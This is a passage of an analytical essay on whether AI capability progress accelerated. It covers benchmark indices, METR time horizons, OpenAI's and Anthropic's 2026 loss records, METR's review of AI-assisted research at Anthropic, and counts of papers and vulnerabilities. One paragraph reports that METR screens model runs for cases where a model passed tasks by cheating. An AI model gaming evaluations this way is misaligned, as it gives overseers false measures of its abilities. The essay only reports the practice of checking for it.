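The split also relies partly on hindsight. The test forecasts begin with data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June for the ECI and September for mathematics. For most of that period nobody had released a reasoning model, so a forecaster would not have known to draw a second line.

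In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines, which rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the lines were 4.7 points apart, a jump equal to nearly nine months' progress at the slower rate.

However, the other models also began to improve faster around April 2024, which a single line for them doesn't show. Their record rose by only 1.4 points from the first GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. A line through the eight records from that GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, climbs by nearly 11 points a year. Compared with this line, the September jump is still about 5 points, but the slope for reasoning models is only about a third steeper. This is weak evidence, because the eight models were chosen after looking at the data. It does suggest that the jump is more clearly linked to reasoning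 models than the faster pace is, since the pace began to pick up several months before the first reasoning model appeared.

### WeirdML

A single straight line gave the best forecasts of results on WeirdML, which showed no sign of acceleration. A model gets five attempts to submit working code for each problem and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits.

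The test was limited by the short record from before reasoning models and by the lack of a smoothly slowing curve among those it compared. If progress on WeirdML was gradually slowing, the quadratic and the other curves could not bend downwards, so a straight line would have been the best fit available.

### Curves that level off

None of the eight curves has a ceiling. The split and the piecewise model could show a slowdown, but only as a change from one constant pace to another. The study was therefore a good test of whether progress had accelerated since 2023, but it could not test whether progress was accelerating on the way to a limit, as happens in the lower half of a logistic curve.

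METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* considers a logistic curve for the time horizon and rejects it. On the data from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. METR calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no slowdown, and adds that small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. The second reason is stronger, because the early part of a logistic curve is so close to an exponential that growth could look exponential even with a ceiling fairly close above the latest models.

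The ECI shows no sign of a ceiling either. The last three records in Epoch AI's September data are all slightly above the straight line for reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 set the latest on 9 June 2026, and no model in the data beat it before September, but a pause of that length is within the normal scatter. Short periods like this can mislead. The record climbed at 9 or 10 points a year from the end of 2024 to October 2025 and at 18 over the next eight months, so someone who looked only at the first period could have seen a slowdown, and someone who looked only at the second a new acceleration.

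### Why progress sped up

Epoch AI favours reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as the explanation. A program can test whether code runs or whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, so a model can practise on such problems without a person judging each attempt. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. If this explanation is correct, progress on work that is hard to check may have sped up much less, or not at all.

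WeirdML's problems also have checkable answers, since a program can score them automatically, so the benchmark fits this explanation less well than it first seems to. The explanation holds only if the training mostly improved performance on long tasks where a model can use tools, test its work and try again. That improvement would still matter a great deal, because much of software engineering is like this. A better test would need a benchmark outside programming and mathematics that covers models from both before and after 2024. Epoch AI says a shortage of benchmarks covering enough models limits its analysis.

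Reasoning models also use more computing power per answer, because they write out long chains of intermediate steps. This increase happened over the same few months as the heavier reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI's split can't separate the two. OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use extra computing on each answer, give a rough idea of how much it improves scores. On the ECI, o3-pro scored about half a point above o3 in 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three points is eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace, and the margins of error on the two GPT-5.5 scores overlap.

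Using more compute per answer may have contributed to the recent slope, partly because several of the records belong to Pro models, but it does not look like the main source of the 36-point rise since GPT-4. However, both models in each of these pairs already reason at length, so the comparisons do not measure the effect of the first step, from answering almost immediately to working through a problem. That step could have raised scores far more, and it is a natural explanation for a one-off jump.

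Some of the speed-up may have been other models catching up with GPT-4. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, the record would barely move until they did, and the return to a normal pace would then look like an acceleration. Both the ECI and the time horizon show slow progress after GPT-4, then fast progress. On the ECI, though, the slow period depends heavily on one uncertain score. The original GPT-4 scores 126.2, with an interval from about 121 to 130, while a version released three months later scores only 121.9. If the first score is a few points too high, much of the slow year disappears. Catching up also can't explain why the faster pace continued. Reasoning models had been improving at about 14 points a year for 21 months when Claude Fable 5 came out, far longer than it should take to make up for one slow year.

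The growth of reinforcement learning was another kind of catching up, and it could have lasted longer. It started from a small share of training budgets, so developers could increase it several times over without spending much more in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about a tenth as much computing power on reinforcement learning for o3 as on pretraining. A launch slide for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, implied equal amounts, though Epoch AI thinks the true ratio was somewhere in between. This growth has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget.

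If this growth were driving progress, a large increase should have brought a large gain, but Grok 4 scored almost exactly the same as o3 on the ECI. Its time horizon was 110 minutes, compared with 91 for o3. This is only one comparison, between two companies with different methods, but Greenblatt also saw no very large jumps from the scale-ups of 2025. Still, growing budgets could account for part of the 14 points a year, and forecasters who extend that trend are assuming that something will replace the budgets' contribution.

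A shared flaw could have produced the same speed-up in all three measures. They cover many of the same models, concentrate on similar skills and use the same S-shaped curve to convert scores to a scale, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Developers also choose which benchmarks to aim for, and test designers write new ones around what the latest models can almost do.

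One known flaw in the time-horizon scale would have made an acceleration in 2024 look smaller. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for an AI, so horizons should rise too easily through that range. The best models passed through most of it between GPT-4 and October 2024, when the horizon starts to grow faster in Epoch AI's fit. A corrected scale would therefore show slower progress before that date and a sharper speed-up after it. This doesn't rule out other shared flaws, but it makes the time-horizon result harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale.

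Models very probably began improving faster at programming, mathematics and similar work during 2024. The arrival of reasoning models is a good explanation for a jump that autumn, but the faster rate of improvement probably has several causes, and no one can tell from the public scores how much each contributed.

### Why newer models are harder to measure

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, which covers public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research. Its title describes these abilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR now has its own capability index, the MCI, in addition to the time horizon. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, said some abilities were still growing exponentially.

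METR's old tasks had become too easy. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Understanding AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's ability. By May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. If horizons double every four months, they grow from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months.

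Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. To have four people attempt a task that takes a working week, METR has to pay for about 160 hours of skilled work for one point on the difficulty scale. Planned Obsolescence points out that METR relies on estimated human times more often for long tasks than for shorter ones. The number of tasks matters too, because luck alone doesn't determine which half of the tasks at its horizon a model passes. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. With only a handful of very long tasks, the measured horizon depends largely on which ones METR chose.

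Each evaluation also requires checks beyond automatic scoring. METR runs a model about a thousand times across its tasks, then uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which the model passed by cheating. The process takes at least one or two weeks. METR can't test every model, and in the spring of 2026 it had no published horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. If a model near the frontier is missing, the trend can look flat for a few months and the next result can look like a jump.

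No program can mark work that depends on judgement. In the November update, METR's staff had to score the evaluations that models designed. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests but thought much more work was needed. Human scoring is slow and people disagree, so a series of human-scored results will probably be shorter and noisier than the coding record. It will be a long time before anyone can test such a series for a change of pace like the one in 2024.

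Forecasters have used ECI scores to estimate horizons that METR hasn't measured. Naam compared such estimates with the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, as would an error in all of METR's human times. But Naam finds that the ratio is growing, which would mean that benchmark results are improving faster than AI's performance on the work they are supposed to represent.

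## The 2026 breaks in laboratories' internal records

AI companies see their own progress before anyone else does. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a record of pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text it has not trained on. METR also reported on an internal capability index at Anthropic. All three records show progress speeding up, but at different dates and by very different amounts.

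### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models (pretrained, but not trained with reinforcement learning) on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to below 0.8 by November 2026, which means the typical probability models gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to about 45 percent. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), offered the figures as a first step towards shared safety standards, although competitors can also use them to see where the company stands.

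For most of that time loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to the record. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026. A fall of 0.1 that would take four and a half years at the first rate takes less than eight months at the second. The fit leaves out the latest model on the chart, which is unreleased and has an even lower loss.

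The second slope is 7.1 times the first, but Techkoll reports that METR got ratios from about four to ten, depending on how it fitted the trend. The ratio is unstable because the earlier slope is so close to zero. If the earlier slope were 0.039, the ratio would be 4, and if it were 0.016, the ratio would be nearly 10, even though loss would be falling just as fast now. The later slope comes from only about nine months of models.

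GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was larger than the models released around it, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. So the first part of the steep stretch mostly returned OpenAI to a loss it had already reached with a bigger model. A frontier series of these losses would be flat between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, and the break would come later, with even fewer models after it.

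### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

A steeper fall is surprising because pretraining normally has diminishing returns. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, loss falls predictably as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power, and it follows a power law. With a floor added, the law for computing power is

L = E + B·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, E is the floor that no model can beat, C is the computing power used in training, and B and α are constants. Better methods act like extra computing power, so C can stand for effective computing power, the amount used multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

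Under this law, each tripling of C removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. Suppose the loss is 0.9, with invented values of 0.5 for the floor and 0.15 for α. If C triples every year, the loss falls by 0.061 in the first year, 0.052 in the second and 0.044 in the third. The fall should keep slowing while C grows at a steady rate, so a fall that suddenly becomes seven times faster needs an explanation.

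With the same invented values, at a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 a year means that effective computing power is growing only 1.4-fold a year, and a fall of 0.156 means about 13-fold. Both rates need explaining, because 13-fold is very high and 1.4-fold is oddly low, given Tadepalli's estimate that software efficiency alone was growing 2.5-fold a year. Before the break, OpenAI's base models seem to have improved more slowly than the methods of the time allowed, perhaps because the company used its efficiency gains to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction.

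The effective computing power needed to cut the loss depends heavily on the loss floor, which nobody knows. Cutting the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 takes about 7 times as much if the floor is 0.5 and about 100 times as much if it is 0.7.

### What could have bent the curve

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) argues that a backlog explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have used the computing power it had accumulated for a few larger training runs in succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for a large run of three or four months. gw calls this explanation the hypothesis to beat, without claiming it is definitely true, and criticises METR for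 leaving it out.

This is arithmetically possible without anyone having done research faster than before. Two years of unused software gains at 2.5-fold a year would be worth about 6-fold. Another nine months of ordinary gains would double that to about 12-fold, more than the 7-fold needed if the floor is 0.5. If the floor is 0.7, training runs would also have to be about eight times as large, which is a big increase but possible for a company with spare computing power.

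*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a different setting. If companies agreed to cap their models' loss, they would keep discovering better methods without using them. A company that later dropped the cap could improve its models very quickly until they were back near their original trend. An unplanned pause in pretraining should have the same result. If so, the steep part of OpenAI's curve is temporary.

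Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives this account some support. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that never paused has no backlog to release, so its break should be smaller. The two companies used different text, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

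AI-assisted research is a poor explanation for the start of the break, because the dates don't fit. If a large training run takes three or four months, a model that appeared in February or March 2026 must have started training in 2025, and researchers must have chosen its methods earlier still. In March, OpenAI's agents still failed at most of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. AI could have contributed much more to the models of the following autumn. But Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, which suggests he doesn't think the main effect has come yet.

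The measurement might be at fault. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the sample into 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. Adding back that hidden progress of about 0.05 would make the earlier fall roughly 0.035 a year instead of 0.022, and the later fall four to five times as fast as the earlier one, instead of seven. This would shrink the break but not remove it, because the tokenizer changed in 2024 and only another change in 2026 could have created a break at that date.

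Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits the sample is small. A small sample matters less here than usual because every model predicts the same text. An unusually difficult file raises every model's loss, so its effect mostly cancels out when one compares models.

A sample that happens to suit the newer models would be a bigger problem. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. More code in training would lower the loss on code without necessarily making the model better at anything else. And if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the sample, later models trained on similar code might predict it unusually well.

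Larsen and colleagues list other ways to change a model's loss, such as training it to predict several tokens at once. In their most extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that does occur. They present this as a way to game a limit that companies might agree on, not as an explanation of OpenAI's chart. But loss tracks ability only while developers keep training models in much the same way.

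More data could distinguish these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs. OpenAI could also measure the things in the table's other columns, or outsiders could watch for them.

| Explanation | Loss against computing power | Loss on prose and mathematics | Next few models |
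|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs after a pause | Close to the old curve | Falls too | Slower progress |
| Delayed research arriving together | Below the old curve | Falls too | Slower progress |
| AI-assisted research | Further and further below the old curve | Falls too | Fast progress continues |
| More code in training | Below the old curve | Falls much less | Slower progress |
| Change of tokenizer | Sudden shift at the change | Similar shift, which disappears if measured per character | No lasting effect |

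The second and third rows differ mainly in what happens next, so for now the most useful evidence would be a history of the methods. If OpenAI listed the main improvements in each base model, with the date someone first found each one and how much AI had helped, outsiders could see whether the 2026 models drew on old ideas or new ones. The backlog is currently the best single explanation for the timing, but it is much less certain that the backlog explains the whole fall up to GPT-6.2.

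### Why capability indices show no break in February

The ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, show no matching break in finished models at that date. In METR's note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich say they would have expected one, because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

Models also appear to differ in how well they use long outputs, such as the intermediate work that reasoning models write before answering. Both indices let models write at length, so a company can raise its scores by training its models to use long outputs better, even if the base model's loss hardly changes. Each source of improvement has contributed different amounts to OpenAI's models over time.

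GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest example, with roughly equal losses but scores 22 points apart. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning in general produced big gains on measures such as the ECI with almost no change in loss, and that loss therefore misses much of what makes models capable.

This explains well why capability rose in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat, but it explains 2026 less well. Suppose better base models supplied just 1 of the 14 points the ECI was gaining each year. If that contribution grew sevenfold, as the slope of the loss did, it would now be 7 points. The ECI would then keep its old pace only if the contribution from everything else fell from 13 points to 7 at about the same time.

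That would be a strange coincidence unless one change caused the other, which may have happened. Reinforcement learning could not keep taking a larger share of training budgets, so its contribution was bound to slow. A company that expected this would have had good reason to move researchers and computers back to pretraining. The two contributions would then tend to offset each other, though not necessarily exactly.

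The indices may also have missed a real break. A change in February 2026 leaves less than a year of scores after it, and tests on records that short fail to detect most moderate accelerations. No one knows how many index points a fall of 0.1 in loss corresponds to. If it is only two or three, a real break could be too small to distinguish from the scatter in the scores.

In principle, evaluators could easily test the hypothesis in METR's note by running OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output length. If the hypothesis is right, scores under the limit should be nearly flat before 2026 and then rise much faster, while scores without the limit rise steadily throughout. If scores under the limit also show no break, the fall in loss either is partly an artefact or has little to do with the abilities that benchmarks measure.

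### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's index also has a break, several months earlier than the one in OpenAI's loss. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

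The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which also covers models the company has not released. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

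When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, in which case part of the steep rise came from later scores reflecting ability more accurately. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's series is the better guide.

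METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

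Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would probably not settle the question.

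The redactions matter most for the 80 percent figure, because anyone can refit the AECI chart but the reasons for crediting AI are hidden. dprkay noticed that one Anthropic researcher's favourite explanation appears in the assessment only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Of the eleven researchers the assessment quotes, two mention hiring, and one of them ranks it above everything else. These are the opinions of a few people, but they work at the company, and they don't all credit AI.

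Whether the pace has doubled also matters under Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

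METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks the company has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The AECI alone can't show whether progress is above or below twice the old rate, because its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

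### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra also worked out what a doubling would imply if AI had caused it. Progress in capability comes from more training compute and better software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress, so it must improve more than twice as fast. If software used to supply half of the progress, its contribution has to triple for the total to double. If it used to supply two thirds, its contribution has to grow 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

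Better software in turn depends on both experiments and people's work. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't increase, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the work done. Doubling the pace then requires four times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Researchers would also use up ideas faster, making new ones harder to find, so after several months at the higher pace they would need to do even more work. Cotra estimates that they would need to do about ten times as much, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

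That figure is close to the speedup of about 12-fold that Anthropic's staff informally report from using internal models. But Cunningham and colleagues doubted even Anthropic's earlier fourfold figure, and technical workers in METR's survey put their own gain at twofold or less. In this model, a twofold gain in labour would raise the pace of software progress only about 1.4-fold. If people's true gain is nearer twofold than tenfold, AI can't have doubled the overall pace, so either the AECI overstates the acceleration or something else caused much of it.

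The calculation could also be wrong in the other direction. AI might help researchers choose more valuable experiments, so that a smaller gain in working speed could produce as much progress.

### A jump and a smaller change of slope

dprkay accepts that Anthropic has sped up but suspects that METR's chart overstates the change of slope. The new trend on that chart is about 29 points a year, so the old one must have been about 15. dprkay's alternative, a jump at the arrival of Claude Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits well and implies about 25 points a year.

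The two fits produce forecasts that diverge by only about 4 points a year, or roughly three months of progress at the old rate. The choice between them matters more for identifying the cause. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, so its size could explain the jump without any contribution from AI-assisted research.

METR's confidence about training compute seems to count against this, but dprkay suggests two ways to reconcile them. METR may have meant only that compute was not growing faster than before, which would rule out compute as the cause of a steeper slope but not of a jump. Or Mythos may have been on the same compute trend as Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it, which would make Mythos look unusually strong by comparison.

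The Opus models have also improved since then, at nearly 35 points a year by dprkay's fit. They can't keep that up for long without overtaking the Mythos models, which improve by only 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay thinks the smaller Opus models may be catching up by learning from the outputs of Mythos, a gain that would end once they had caught up. Fitting one AECI trend to both families would make some of this temporary progress look like a lasting increase in pace.

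dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently. That would be closer to smooth acceleration than to a single break. The error bars on the scores are wide enough to allow this or either of the other two shapes, and dprkay also lists plain noise among the possible explanations.

### One speed-up at each laboratory

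Another reply questions whether Anthropic's acceleration was new. In a comment on the assessment, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) breaks the ordinary ECI down by company. The doubling of pace in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was an acceleration at OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show nothing similar that year. As far as the sparse data show, Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025 instead, so each company has had one roughly twofold acceleration.

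In an invented example of how this would look from outside, Company A starts ahead and gains 6 points a year until year 1, then 12 a year. Company B gains 7 points a year until year 2, then 14 a year.

| Year | Company A | Company B | Record | Gain in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 106 | 105 | 106 | 6 |
| 2 | 118 | 112 | 118 | 12 |
| 3 | 130 | 126 | 130 | 12 |
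| 4 | 142 | 140 | 142 | 12 |
| 5 | 154 | 154 | 154 | 12 |
| 6 | 166 | 168 | 168 | 14 |

Both companies double their pace, but the record doubles its pace only once. B's speed-up in year 2 doesn't affect the record until B takes the lead four years later, and even then it adds only 2 points a year. Someone who studied B alone would therefore report a dramatic change in year 2, when the record shows none. This could be why METR's ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers, whose models had partly sped up already.

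nostalgebraist therefore asks why the later break should need a new cause. People credit the first to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and the second to AI agents that help with research. Yet the two breaks look alike, and Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. That would also fit METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

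The timing fits this explanation poorly but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its break, whereas OpenAI's faster pace began with its first reasoning models or slightly before them. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic trained its early reasoning models with much less reinforcement learning and scaled it up in the second half of 2025. Anthropic could confirm or rule this out by publishing how much computing power it used for each stage of training.

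Anthropic's loss curve is also some evidence against this explanation. If reinforcement learning hardly changes loss, a speed-up that came entirely from it should leave the loss curve as it was. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so its pretraining probably improved as well. The change is too unclear to be strong evidence, and it came some months after the break in the index. But it suggests that a late arrival of reinforcement learning could explain the start of the acceleration better than its continuation.

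Data from other companies could test these explanations better than further analysis of these two. If reinforcement learning caused the breaks, each developer's pace should roughly double once, soon after it scales up that training, even if its researchers make little use of AI. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the breaks should come in late 2025 or 2026 at every company whose researchers rely heavily on AI, including OpenAI, whose pace had already doubled once.

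## Whether scientific output has accelerated

The evidence for a break in 2026 comes mostly from inside two companies. If AI has also sped up research elsewhere, the public should already be seeing more papers, more solved problems and better algorithms. Some records of scientific output go back centuries, which gives a much longer baseline than any AI benchmark.

### Three centuries of publications

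In a 1951 paper, *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted the papers published each year and found that the physics literature doubled every ten or eleven years. One specialised field, the theory of determinants and matrices, grew in the same way at first, then by a constant number of papers each year. Pendlebury, in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, quotes Price's later finding that the number of journals had doubled every ten to fifteen years since the early eighteenth century.

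In 1963 Price argued that the growth of science had to end. His book, now in print as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, says science had grown by five orders of magnitude in three centuries. By then it employed about 2 percent of the labour force and used a similar share of national income, according to The New York Review of Books. Another hundredfold growth would bring both to 200 percent. Price wrote that there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*. He therefore expected growth to follow a logistic curve and thought it had already begun to level off.

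In *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz tested whether scientific output has accelerated, using four publication databases, one of which goes back to 1670. They fitted curves to the running total of all publications up to 2018. A single exponential curve grows by 4.1 percent a year, doubling every 17.3 years, but a series of exponentials, with the break dates estimated from the data, fits much better.

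| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

A single logistic curve can't produce this pattern, because its percentage growth rate only falls, while the growth rate of science rose twice. For all publications, the logistic also scored 188 points worse than a plain exponential on the BIC, the measure of fit and complexity used earlier for AI records. For the physical and technical sciences, it scored 15 points better, though the paper rejects it in general. Both single curves scored thousands of points worse than the versions with breaks.

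The break dates are less certain than those scores suggest. A running total carries every past year's count forward, so its errors accumulate as they do in a random walk. Bornmann and colleagues treat the errors as independent because their fit explains over 99 percent of the variation, but many smooth curves would fit a running total that well. The dates are still plausible as rough turning points because they match the industrial revolution, a long depression and the recovery after the Second World War. Bornmann and colleagues don't test whether those events caused the breaks.

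Price was wrong that growth had begun to level off. Wagner and Kim, in an article excerpted in Digital Scholarship's *The Price of Big Science*, also found publications still growing exponentially. But Price had allowed up to a century for growth to stop. At the rate since 1952, a hundredfold increase on the 1963 total would take until about 2056, so his argument about limits has not yet been tested.

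Individual scientists do not seem to have published faster during this growth. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists by Fanelli and Larivière, which found no overall rise in papers per scientist since 1900 after adjusting for co-authorship. The growth came from having more scientists. If AI let each scientist do more, that would be a new source of growth, but the cumulative number of papers would show it slowly. If yearly output doubled overnight, the cumulative number a year later would be only about 5 percent above its old trend.

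### Submissions to arXiv

Monthly counts show changes sooner. arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026). Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year for the first eight years and 40 percent a year for the next two. That is roughly a quadrupling of the growth rate, which only doubled at the largest break in the publication record, around 1810. But arXiv is a single website, and three monthly counts can't show when the change happened.

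Growth was also uneven. Submissions in arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the other categories roughly doubled. arXiv complained of thin papers with a very narrow scope and of "salami papers", which split one study into several. If researchers split every study in two, the number of papers would double with no extra research.

Gault (2026) reports that arXiv's moderators were struggling to keep up. The surge had produced about 9,000 support tickets, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 028*. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. There were still 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Any later slowdown in submissions could result from the cap rather than from researchers writing fewer papers.

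### METR's search for a break in January 2026

METR's August study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, checked whether about twenty public records of discovery grew faster after January 2026, which METR chose as a plausible date for AI's effects to appear. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system. The table compares the number disclosed in all of 2025 with the number in part of 2026. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library, and cURL is a tool for transferring data.

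| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

These changes are far too large to be chance. The US national database of vulnerabilities, which covers all kinds of software, had also matched its 2025 total by early August. How much of the rise AI caused is less clear. At Microsoft, only about 1 percent of the 2026 disclosures credit AI. People may have used AI without mentioning it, or they may have searched harder by ordinary methods because they feared that attackers had AI. Companies also spent heavily on the search. In April, Anthropic said it would donate up to $100 million in access to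 one of its models for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

Severity ratings are a partial check on whether people were just reporting trivial flaws. The more serious categories generally grew less, but at cURL the number of flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026. AI is credited in only 3 of those 14.

The security company VulnCheck counted 45 percent more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have exploited. Exploitation often follows disclosure by months or years, so this gap may narrow.

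A burst of this kind may not last, because each flaw can be found only once. Suppose a program contains 100 unknown flaws, programmers add 6 new ones a year, and people have been finding about 6 a year. A new tool then finds 40 percent of the existing flaws each year. Discoveries jump to 42 in the first year and then fall to 28, 19, 14 and 11, on their way back to 6. The tool works as well as before, but fewer flaws are left to find. Someone who saw only the first year would report a sevenfold acceleration. Actual discoveries could stay high for longer if models keep improving, or if AI-written code adds flaws faster than human programmers did.

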